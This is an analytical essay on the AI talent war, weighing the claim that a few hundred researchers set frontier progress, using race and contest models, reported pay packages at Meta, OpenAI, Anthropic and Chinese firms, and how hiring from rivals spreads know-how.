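# What follows for the AI race if a few hundred researchers set its pace

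## What the claim says and why the size of a lead matters

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Frontier developers in the United States include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the companies close behind include ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. All of them need data, people and compute, which is the computing power used to train models, run experiments and serve users. Many in the industry believe that the right people are the hardest of these to get. The usual version of this belief is that a few hundred researchers, whom nobody can soon replace, set the pace of frontier AI progress. We call this the scarcity claim, and we call these people, whoever they are, the key researchers.

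The claim matters because AI developers are in a race in which being first is worth so much that each is tempted to give up caution for speed. If a few hundred researchers determine who comes first, companies will outbid one another to hire them, and the researchers will take their know-how with them when they change jobs. Spies and governments will take an interest in them. The researchers may also gain some say over how carefully their employers work. Whether any of this follows depends on exactly what the claim means.

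### Four statements in one

The claim combines four statements that can be true or false separately: the pool of key researchers is small, it grows slowly, more people or more compute cannot make up for the loss of its members, and much of what these researchers know is tacit. Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person has gained from experience and that nobody has fully written down, such as which experiments failed.

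A bidding war for researchers depends on a small pool that grows slowly. If higher pay quickly brought equally good researchers into the field, a company could hire them instead of bidding for its rivals' stars. As long as the pool stayed small, the bidding would continue even if textbooks covered everything these researchers know. Immigration and exit controls have much the same basis, since a state gains little by keeping a researcher if its rival can soon train an equally good one.

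Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that first had it to others. Hiring researchers adds much to diffusion only when they know things that papers and code leave out, because otherwise a rival can read the papers or steal the code. The pool of researchers need not be small, since a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it.

Researchers who threaten to leave unless their employer takes more care have leverage only if they are hard to replace, meaning that the next-best available person would have made only a small part of their contribution. Even a world-famous scientist has little leverage if their deputy is nearly as good.

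The four statements also conflict with one another over time. When a researcher takes know-how to a new employer, colleagues there learn it, and more people have it. Strong diffusion therefore makes slow growth less likely to last, and anyone who expects both a permanent shortage and rapid leakage has to explain how both can be true.

### The published counts

One of the earlier estimates came from Naveen Rao, who led work on generative AI at Databricks, a data company. He thought that perhaps no more than two hundred or so people worldwide were both highly qualified and experienced enough to train large language models, as he told the Wall Street Journal (Fortune, 2024). In 2025, eight sources involved in recruiting gave Reuters estimates ranging from a few dozen to around a thousand (Gulf Times). Experts cited in a Euronews analysis put the number at probably a few hundred researchers and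 technical leaders (Mediafax, *Salarii de un milion de dolari pe an și bonusuri uriașe*, May 2026).

More recent figures come from recruiters. Aaron Sines, who leads AI hiring at the agency Razoroo, puts the number at 1,000 worldwide and 2,000 at most, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in October 2026. A headhunter told the technology outlet 36Kr that only "those 200 people" in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. His remark appears in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* (September 2026), an article on the Chinese hiring frenzy. In the same article, a ByteDance recruiter says the company's 2024 target list had a few hundred names.

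These people are counting different things. Sines counts anyone who can build a foundation model and get it into use, while the Chinese headhunter counts only people who can take charge of the largest training runs. This difference alone could account for most of the spread between 200 and 2,000, and it makes the rough agreement on "a few hundred" less impressive. None of the reports explains how the estimates were made.

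Nearly everyone who supplies a count of these researchers gains from a low one. Recruiters can charge more when clients think candidates are rare, and founders can raise more money on the strength of their teams. For example, Reuters reported that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, was closing a record seed round for a company with about 60 people and no product on the market. These incentives don't make the counts false, but they are a reason to treat the counts as statements about what the market believes. That may be enough to explain bidding, since companies bid on what they believe.

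The claim that the group of top researchers grows slowly has weaker support than the claim that it is small. The number of different authors with accepted papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rose from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, which reports on research by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. Their study, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, calls the contest between American and Chinese models essentially a proxy competition for talent. An elite that grows by a factor of 2.7 in three years is hardly fixed. People also join from outside the field. Sébastien Bubeck, who left Microsoft for OpenAI, told Reuters that his team includes very gifted mathematicians who would not have entered the field without its recent progress.

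A defender of the claim can answer that a conference paper is poor evidence that someone can run a training job on ten thousand chips. 36Kr's reporters make roughly this point when they say that only a few companies have the compute and data for such runs, and that only a few people within those companies get to lead one. This is probably the best argument for slow growth. But if they are right, the shortage of compute is partly causing the shortage of people, because more people would learn to lead large runs if more companies could do them.

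The evidence on tacit knowledge is more concrete. Segye Ilbo gives examples of what papers and code don't fully convey, namely which training data a team threw away, which experiments brought no improvement, and what changes the next model needs. Chinese researchers speak of "recipes", which cover model size, data mix, the training route and various small tricks. A complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, according to 36Kr, so someone who remembers the result can save a rival a lot of money.

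### How many would have to quit

Terence Coelho asked a more precise question on an internet forum. If you knew the record of every researcher at the top AI companies and could choose which of them quit, how many would have to leave at once to halve the speed of frontier progress over the next year? The companies could hire replacements immediately.

This counterfactual test is the right one for irreplaceability, and a short list of important people does not pass it. Such a list shows who did the work that mattered, but not how soon someone else would have done it or who is free to do the next piece of work.

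Coelho suggested, as a working assumption, that there are about 10,000 researchers whose contributions follow an 80/20 Pareto distribution, so that the top fifth do four fifths of the work. In this distribution, the top fraction p of researchers contributes p^0.139 of the total. If progress is simply the sum of everyone's contributions, the top 67 researchers account for half of it. On these assumptions, the claim that a few hundred researchers set the pace looks modest, if anything.

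If the companies hire replacements who each do a quarter of what the departed person did, about 540 people have to quit before progress halves. If each replacement does 40 percent, the figure is about 2,700. At 50 percent, all 10,000 would have to quit, and above that no number of resignations is enough. Finding thousands of such replacements in a year is implausible, which is a fair objection to the larger figures. The answer also depends on how unequal the researchers' contributions are. If the top fifth did only half the work, it would take 2,000 departures to halve progress even with no replacements.

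So the same list of star names would fit whether "a few hundred" is right or off by a factor of ten in either direction. Settling the number would require measuring how skewed contributions are and how good the next-best person is, and neither measurement is available. In *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), Epoch AI says it knows of no good way to quantify researcher quality.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, offers an argument for why more researchers can't replace better ones. Imagine a developer with enough compute to run ten large experiments at a time. An outstanding researcher gets insights from three of the ten, and a very good one from two. Adding more very good researchers does little if they all find the same two. Whoever is best at picking experiments is then very valuable, and a larger group of others can't fill that role. The argument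 depends on the very good researchers thinking alike; if they have different hunches, a group of them might well find the third insight. Epoch AI also warns against judging researchers' ability by their pay. When one person's work reaches a billion users, a slight advantage in ability can earn a far higher salary.

ByteDance offers some evidence on the other side. An employee told 36Kr that Seed, the company's model-building division, deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research areas, so that if a competitor hires away one entire team, the other can fill the gap. According to the same article, nearly 70 of Seed's key technical staff left in 2025, and one employee's confidence is weak evidence that their departures did no harm. But ByteDance can replace people because it keeps extra researchers from the same small pool. This protects it from competitors' hiring, but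 it wouldn't help the industry as a whole if both teams quit together, and Coelho's test is about the industry. The scarcity claim tends to blur this distinction. A researcher may be easy for one employer to replace even though the group is hard for everyone to replace. The reverse can also be true, if a small company depends on a researcher whom others could match.

### A race in which the gap decides the caution

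A lead is the time a rival would need to match what the front-runner can do now. In the spring of 2026, a commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a conditional pledge to stop work, estimated that developers such as Meta and xAI were two to five months behind. The commenter divided the gap between the best models on a capability index, about five points, by the rate at which the leaders' scores rise, about 13.6 points a year. This method is crude, but it gives an idea of the size of the leads.

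*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of why such gaps matter. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its s, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

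A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of a good outcome if it wins. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is better for the runner-up when s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently when s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e exceeds 1) without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

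Suppose two teams have enmity 0.8, and the leader has capability 1.5 while the runner-up has 0.9. The lead is 0.6, so the leader's safety is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If the runner-up's capability rises to 1.4, the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5 percent. The leader's capability and its dislike of disaster haven't changed, but it can't hold first place at a higher level of safety. If it tried complete safety, the runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.9. The leader would then cut its safety to get back in front, the runner-up would cut again, and the cycle would continue.

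Researchers affect the model through capability, c. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper that builds on this model, describes capability as the speed a firm can reach with its talent, money and other resources. If the supply of talent is fixed, a rival that hires a researcher from the front-runner raises its own capability and lowers the front-runner's, and both changes shrink the lead.

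Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens with more teams and with more knowledge. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, where a high μ means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting. Setting μ = 2 and e = 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
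| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team seldom wins a race with many teams.

The more surprising result is that knowledge does harm. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would gain it anything, but a team that sees a rival just behind it can. In the model, ignorance is always safest, though the order of the other two cases can flip when enmity is low. People who change employers know how far their old company has got, so hiring from rivals may change what the teams know as well as how capable they are.

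### How far to trust the model

In Armstrong and colleagues' version, the team with the better score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their parameter, decisiveness, sets how strongly a gap in performance affects who wins. As decisiveness grows without limit, they recover the rule that safety equals lead divided by enmity. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety adds little to a team's chance of winning, so teams take more care even when they are close. Mutual knowledge is then safer than secrecy, because rivals that learn they are far apart compete less.

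They expect decisiveness to be low where progress takes rare expertise or a search through many ideas, and high where a technology is the next iteration of an existing one. This complicates the argument that scarce researchers lead to a reckless race. If progress depends on the insight of a few people, it may also be hard to predict, and a narrow lead would then be less dangerous than the simple rule implies.

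Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a dynamic model by Stafford and others in which a larger lead lowers the risk when enmity between rivals is low and raises it when enmity is high. When enmity is high, a desperate laggard may use a technology it has not made safe. This matters more for rival states than for companies, because staff move between companies.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides a little experimental evidence. Volunteers played in pairs, and in each round each player chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that added to the player's own risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, after neither preregistered hypothesis held up, and in the regressions the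 effect of position is only just significant in one specification (p = 0.048) and not significant in another. The opponent's move in the previous round was a much more consistent predictor. So the experiment supports the idea that racing spreads from one competitor to another better than it supports an exact link between lead and caution. It also used volunteers rather than people who run AI companies.

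Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months if they race, and would take 69 under a common rule on how much compute goes into research. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and tuned the model so that racing developers would choose that pace; the model then produced the 69. Most of the difference comes from competition for the commercial prize, and each developer races harder when there are more developers.

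In Gan's model, if every developer published its findings immediately, so that nobody could get ahead, they would all slow to the coordinated pace. In the older model, from *Racing to the Precipice*, tied teams take no safety precautions at all. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' tied teams can still pull ahead by cutting corners, whereas Gan's developers cannot pull ahead at all. A narrow lead is dangerous as long as somebody can still win. Know-how that spreads through hiring arrives late and in pieces, so it narrows leads without eliminating them, which looks more like the dangerous case.

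### The rival picture

All this assumes that much of a developer's capability comes from its people. On the rival view, compute sets the pace. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper on compute pricing, points out that developers buy research performance by paying for both people and compute, and nothing in the race model determines which counts for more. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that when interviewers asked AI researchers what would hold back progress if AI systems supplied abundant research labour, most named the time it takes to run experiments. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. If they are right, a front-runner that loses a few star researchers but keeps its chips also keeps most of its lead. That might not make the race any safer, because progress that comes from running a known recipe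 on more chips is easier to predict, and predictable races are more dangerous in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. The two views are also compatible, since Epoch AI thinks the people who choose the experiments are so hard to replace precisely because compute is scarce.

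## Bidding for a fixed pool of researchers

Suppose the number of key researchers is fixed and each would be equally productive at any company. When a company hires a researcher from a rival, it then gains exactly what the rival loses, and the hire adds nothing to total progress. Economists call such a contest zero-sum. As the companies bid against each other, they pay more and more to move the same people around, and only the researchers end up better off.

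A company can also weaken a rival by persuading its key people to leave, even if it hires none of them. An employee of a large Chinese technology company told 36Kr, in the article that Wallstreetcn carried, that the company had identified a competitor's ten most important people and was trying to get all of them to leave. It encouraged those who would not switch to found start-ups instead, and offered to help them find investors. This is a single anonymous account, but the same article reports that personnel departments mind less when staff leave to found a company than when they join a rival because, as an investor explained, the founders are at least not helping a competitor.

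### The price of half a percentage point

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion. Each employs 100 key researchers, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the 200. If company A hires one researcher from company B, the teams become 101 and 99, and A's chance rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. That half a percentage point is worth $500 million, so A profits from the hire at any price below that. B would lose the same amount, so it will pay up to $500 million to keep her. The bidding can push her pay close to that amount even though the same 200 people go on doing the same research.

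If A instead hires an equally good newcomer from outside the field, it has 101 of 201 researchers, and its chance rises only to about 50.25 percent. The newcomer is worth about $250 million to A and adds to total research. The researcher from B is worth twice as much to A, but half of that value comes from the damage to B, and hiring her adds nothing to total research.

The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) describes real offers in much the same way in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. In this account, buyers base an offer on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person, and the premium comes with the bottleneck position, whoever holds it. If the race ends or the bottleneck moves, the premium disappears, even for someone who has stayed in the same job. Some researchers seem to expect this. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some worry they will lose bargaining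 power once AI systems do more of the work, which is a good reason to accept a large offer now.

A researcher's worth to a company depends as much on how highly the company values winning as on how much the researcher improves its odds. If a company values winning at $1 trillion, a $200 million package breaks even when the researcher improves its odds by 0.02 percentage points. Such a company can therefore pay a fortune to someone it expects to barely affect the outcome.

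### Small differences in ability, large differences in pay

The economist Sherwin Rosen described a more general reason the best-paid people in a field can earn far more than others who are nearly as good. His "superstar effect" requires that one person's work can reach a large market, and that a larger quantity of slightly worse work is a poor substitute for the best. Epoch AI illustrates this with Usain Bolt, who won the 100 metres at the London Olympics by 0.12 seconds and got most of the attention. No team of slower sprinters could have replaced him. Both reach and the spread of pay vary between occupations. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

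Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT's almost one billion users provide the reach, and extra researchers are a poor substitute for good judgement about which experiments to run.

Anthropic's growth shows how a researcher's value can rise with the company's reach alone. The company took in $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If hiring a researcher instead of the next-best person raised revenue by 1 percent, that advantage would have been worth about $410,000 in 2023 and $330 million in those nine months of 2026, with no improvement in the researcher's ability.

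Pay is therefore a bad measure of contribution. Epoch AI's rough estimates range from around $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a star, but that doesn't mean the star contributes 600 times as much. Part of the gap may also reflect knowledge of trade secrets, management duties or misjudgement by employers.

High pay is some evidence of what employers believe. If Meta thought ten ordinary researchers could do the work of one star, it would hire the ten. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors in July 2025 that he had become more convinced of the case for small teams. Hundreds or thousands of people can improve Instagram, he said, but superintelligence research needs the smallest group that can hold the whole system in their heads. Segye Ilbo's *스케일AI에 143억달러·팡에 2억달러 이상…기업 인수급 AI 인재 쟁탈전* presents this belief as the reason for Meta's hiring that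 summer.

Epoch AI notes a limit to the superstar effect in a footnote. If many equally good researchers search the same stock of ideas independently, each extra one finds fewer new ideas. Stars would then earn much less if there were more of them. So the superstar effect explains why a small advantage is expensive, but the price still depends on the claimed shortage of top researchers.

### How much of the prize the bidding can consume

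The economist Gordon Tullock developed the standard model of a contest in which every side pays and only one wins. In it, n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. A rival that spends x while the others together spend Y wins with probability x/(x + Y), so its expected profit is Vx/(x + Y) − x. It raises its spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1.

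If all n rivals spend the same amount x, Y equals (n − 1)x, and the equation gives x = V(n − 1)/n². Together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. For a prize of $100 billion, two rivals would spend a total of $50 billion and five would spend $80 billion.

In Tullock's model, the rivals buy something that suppliers can produce in any quantity, such as lobbying. Competing for a fixed pool of researchers is worse for the companies because each hire also shrinks a rival's team. In the earlier example, each of the 200 researchers is worth $500 million to either bidder, so together the researchers could claim the entire $100 billion. The companies could avoid this by agreeing not to bid, but each would be tempted to break the agreement, and competition law may forbid such agreements.

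The formula assumes that the prize is fixed, that one company takes all of it, and that the rivals are equally strong and can raise any sum. Unequal rivals spend less, because the weaker one expects to gain little. If second place is also lucrative, companies bid only for the difference in value between first and second. Unlike most contest spending, salaries are money that the researchers keep. They cost the company, but society loses only if they draw people away from more useful work or provoke job moves that disrupt research.

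### What companies have paid

Company filings give the best-documented pay figures, but only as totals and averages. OpenAI's British subsidiary had about 110 employees in 2025 and paid them over £87 million in wages and £168 million in shares. With pensions, this comes to about £2.3 million each, 109 percent more than in 2024, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. The employees include sales and marketing staff, so the researchers probably received more than the average.

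Anthropic's stock-based pay cost $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October to list its shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that the company has yet to record a further $26.8 billion in awards as an expense. Part of the rise in stock-based pay comes from a larger workforce, so it overstates the increase in pay per person.

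Across OpenAI, stock pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees, according to figures that the company had shown to investors and the Wall Street Journal obtained. That was 46.2 percent of revenue, compared with an average of about 6 percent at 18 technology companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. The total, about $6 billion, is tiny next to the tens of trillions of dollars a year that Epoch AI suggests the winner of the race might gain. Pay for researchers is still far below the share of the prize that the contest model allows, so companies must be discounting the prize heavily, expecting more than one winner, or spending most of their stake on compute.

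The sums for individuals are less certain, and most of the best-known figures come from Meta's 2025 recruiting drive. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang moved to Meta to lead a new superintelligence lab. Mark Zuckerberg contacted candidates himself.

That month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more in annual pay, but that none of his best people had accepted (Entrepreneur, *Meta Is Trying to Poach OpenAI Employees With ‘Giant’ $100 Million Offers*). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" in suggesting that everyone got such offers (Entrepreneur, *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*). In a fuller version of his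 remarks, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler reproduces, Bosworth said that a few leadership roles did command a premium, and that the $100 million was made up of "all these different things" rather than a signing bonus.

Other evidence mostly supports Bosworth's version. Lucas Beyer, who moved to Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office, denied getting a $100 million signing bonus (Gerut, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta*). The Wall Street Journal, which Siegler also quotes, reported that Zuckerberg had offered some people packages of $100 million. Total packages of that size are therefore plausible for a few people, but the main evidence for signing bonuses of that size is a claim by Altman, a rival. Because the number would make Meta's other employees wonder why they earned so much less, Altman had a motive to spread it and Bosworth had a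 motive to play it down. Within weeks of the claim that nobody important had left OpenAI, Fortune (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that Meta had hired four of its researchers. An OpenAI engineer called the departures a "huge loss" in a post that he later deleted, according to The Decoder's *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives* (2025).

The largest package reported for a named researcher went to Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models team. The Japan Times reported that, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, Meta had offered him more than $200 million over several years and Apple did not try to match it. Such packages were mostly in Meta shares. Much of their value depended on meeting performance targets and staying for years, so recipients may never get the full amount, according to a TipRanks summary. For comparison, Fortune (2025) put a Meta research scientist's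 pay at between $305,000 and $581,000 a year. In *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, 钟 (2026) repeats reports of packages of up to $300 million over four years but warns that the published numbers are inflated.

OpenAI responded quickly. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, wrote to staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. He said executives were talking day and night to people with offers, and that the company was adjusting its pay. In August 2025, it gave research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by CTech.

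OpenAI also changed its rules on vesting, the point at which employees come to own the shares they were promised. New hires in the industry usually wait 12 months for their first shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end it, and that xAI made a similar change that summer. The stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). But the wait also gives new hires a reason to stay, so ending it can make them easier to lose as well as easier to recruit.

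Bidding in China now extends well beyond top researchers. 36Kr reports that doctoral interns in core AI areas at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with an average of about 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier. One company pays a signing bonus of three months' salary to recruits who start within a week, two months' salary to those who start within two weeks, and nothing to those who start after three. According to World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*, a person familiar with ByteDance's Seed team says it tries to offer 50 percent more than OpenAI or Anthropic when a candidate has offers from both. These are claims by insiders and recruiters. Many candidates still prefer the American companies.

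In the summer of 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind today's language models, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts protein structures, to Anthropic. In late July, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up she founded with Mira Murati, and within days The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. Axios found that top researchers also care about compute, influence over what gets built, and freedom to follow their own technical approach, so money alone does not decide where they go, as it would in a simple auction.

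### When a move changes total progress

Under the scarcity claim, the number of key researchers is fixed for a time, but how much they get done can still vary. Bidding for them is therefore zero-sum only if they are equally productive wherever they work.

A researcher may achieve more at a company that offers more compute, better colleagues or more authority. One headhunter tells researchers at OpenAI that they could stay as one of several hundred top people, or run the whole effort at a large Chinese company. A move can also put someone in a worse job. A ByteDance researcher told 36Kr that he had turned down a competitor because the role combined image understanding with part of a separate vision model, and he said nobody could do both properly. Better matches are still possible if top researchers are scarce, and if anything they matter more when there are few people to match.

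When researchers change labs, the old team can lose more than the new one gains. After Pang left Apple, Mark Lee, Tom Gunter and Bowen Zhang followed him from the same team to Meta, and others went to OpenAI, Cohere and xAI. About a dozen key researchers and engineers left Apple's AI organisation in 2025, Segye Ilbo reports, when Pang's team had only 50 to 60 people. Apple appointed a new head and put managers between him and most of the researchers. A team that has to reorganise and hire at the same time probably gets less research done, though nobody outside Apple can say how much less. If suitable researchers are as scarce as claimed, the damage is worse because replacements take longer to find.

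If the claim is true, labs cannot escape the zero-sum result by quickly finding equally good newcomers, though this limit is temporary. High pay is already attracting people from other fields. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken more than 80 professors from American universities over the past few years, according to a count by The Atlantic that 钟 cites. Their fields include mathematics, physics, philosophy and economics as well as computer science. Some of them could presumably contribute within a year or two. Students who choose a doctorate because of today's salaries will take longer.

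The growth of individual companies is harder to interpret. By one count, from the data provider People in AI, Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent in a year, and its median researcher had been there for only 0.8 years. The pool is growing fast if most of the newcomers came from outside the frontier developers, but if they came from rivals, researchers are just moving between companies.

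The shortage may still outlast the first wave of newcomers, because the standard keeps rising. In 2024, according to 36Kr, people who had trained models on a thousand chips were already scarce, and investors rushed to fund a founder who had managed more than 4,000. Now the experience that counts is with ten thousand chips. Newcomers may therefore master the previous generation of training runs while the group that can lead the next one stays small. This is the most plausible reason the shortage would last through years of very high pay, but it holds only while the largest runs keep growing.

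### Whether bidding speeds up the race

Bidding probably speeds up progress over several years, since it brings more people into the field and moves some of them to places where they can do more. It may slow progress in the months after a company hires away a rival's researchers, because managers spend time on counter-offers and teams lose people mid-project. Axios points out that research depends on trust and on teams that work together for long periods. It is unclear which effect is larger. A company that pays twice as much for the same team gets no more research for the extra money.

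Bidding for researchers can widen or narrow the leading company's lead, depending on who wins. The superstar effect favours companies with many users and a lot of compute, because they gain the most from a small improvement. If those companies are already ahead, bidding widens their lead. Meta was an exception in 2025. It had billions of users and plenty of cash but was behind on models, so its hires from OpenAI could narrow the gap, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a narrower gap is more dangerous.

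The results for Meta look modest so far. It hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to the same People in AI count. A star and a junior scientist count equally in these totals, so Meta could have lost seven people on balance and still improved its team. But some of the prized recruits soon left too, a few of them for OpenAI, so a company that gains a lead by hiring can easily lose it the same way.

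Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company would rather let people leave than raise pay to match rivals' offers, according to ifeng's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). His reasons are fairness among employees and the company's culture. Refusing is easier for a company that can attract people for less than the highest pay, and Anthropic's shares were about to become very valuable. Still, the example shows that a bidding war depends on companies choosing to keep bidding.

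Raids can also increase the number of competitors. The Chinese company that helped its rival's researchers launch start-ups weakened one opponent but may have created several. In Tullock's model, competitors together spend a larger share of the prize's value as their number grows, and in the race model, adding competitors usually makes disaster more likely.

### Universities, small companies and safety teams

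When professors leave for AI companies, universities lose their research and, as 钟 notes, the people who would have trained the next generation. High salaries may therefore bring more people into AI companies today but leave fewer well-trained ones in ten years. This depends on how many professors keep teaching part-time and how much training the companies take over.

Small companies can lose their leaders. Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, lost its chief executive to Meta. By an incomplete count in ifeng, at least six chief technology officers of start-ups worth over a billion dollars joined Anthropic between late 2024 and mid-2026. Large companies sometimes hire a small company's leading staff without buying the company. This may leave ordinary employees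 with worthless stock options, 宁明亮Seerning points out. The US Justice Department has investigated one such arrangement, between Google and the chatbot company Character.AI.

Small employers can compete in some ways. According to 36Kr, one Shanghai start-up used the offer of a university teaching post to win over a doctoral student who was about to join a competitor. Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face, says a company can hire three or four equally good software engineers in Europe for the cost of one in Silicon Valley. Lower European pay helps with hiring ordinary engineers, but much less with hiring the few people who have led the largest training runs.

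Companies pay the defensive premium for researchers who improve their chance of winning by making models more capable. A safety researcher who finds a reason to delay a release may lower that chance, so a company that cares only about winning would pay little to hire them and might even prefer that they work for a rival. Charities, universities and government institutes that want the same technical skills must compete with salaries set by the race. The pay gap gives good safety researchers who could also do capabilities work a strong financial reason to switch.

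The pay gap should be smaller for safety work that also helps sell products, such as making models follow instructions reliably. It should also be smaller at companies that pay everyone at the same level equally, since pay there depends less on what a rival would offer each researcher. The gap should be largest for safety research that could slow down the company funding it, because competitors have no commercial reason to bid for the people who do it.

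## How hiring from rivals spreads capabilities

A company that outbids a rival for a researcher gets her future work and whatever she remembers of her past work. The bidding calculation left out what she remembers. If her old colleagues also know a method she brings with her, both companies then have it.

### What can leave with a person

Suppose a pretraining researcher leaves a frontier developer for a competitor. She brings general skills, such as knowing how to keep a training run stable on thousands of chips. She could have learned these at several companies, and she may use them wherever she works.

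She might also copy documents or source code before she leaves. These belong to her old employer, her contract almost certainly forbids taking them, and copying often leaves traces on a laptop or server.

Tacit knowledge is hard to classify. A researcher who joins a rival can't leave behind her memory that a cheaper design works in small models and fails in large ones. American law can still protect that knowledge as a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A trade secret can exist in someone's memory as well as in a file. The researcher may take the job, but she may not use or disclose her old employer's secrets there. In practice, nobody, perhaps not even the researcher, can tell whether she avoids a dead end because she remembers it or because she has good judgement.

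*The TEA Set* (1974), a study by the sociologist Harry Collins, found that none of the British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser succeeded from written sources alone. They needed contact with someone who had built a working laser, and a go-between who had not built one was no help. AI research probably depends less on personal contact. Each laboratory had to build its laser by hand, whereas a training program that works on one company's chips will run in much the same way on another's, although the code rarely records what its authors tried first.

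### From the interview to the first skipped experiment

Know-how can leak before anyone changes jobs. A 36Kr article carried by Wallstreetcn calls job interviews the most frequent channel for leaks of technical detail and says some candidates describe how their team works. Even discreet candidates can reveal, for example, that a method works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the effect of such knowledge to that of the first four-minute mile. Once one developer makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and try to repeat it.

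Early on, a researcher hired from a rival probably saves her new employer the most work by remembering the results of experiments it can then skip. Suppose a company has five plausible designs for its next model, only one of them works at full scale, and it can test one at a time. If it tests them in random order, it needs three runs on average to find the right one. If the new researcher remembers that three of the designs failed at her old company, two are left, and the average falls to one and a half runs.

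If a run takes three months and costs 50 million yuan, which is within the range 36Kr gives for a complete experiment, she saves the company four and a half months and 75 million yuan. If she remembered which design worked, she would save two runs, or six months. Most of the benefit in this example comes from knowing what failed, and the company would still have to do one run even if she remembered everything.

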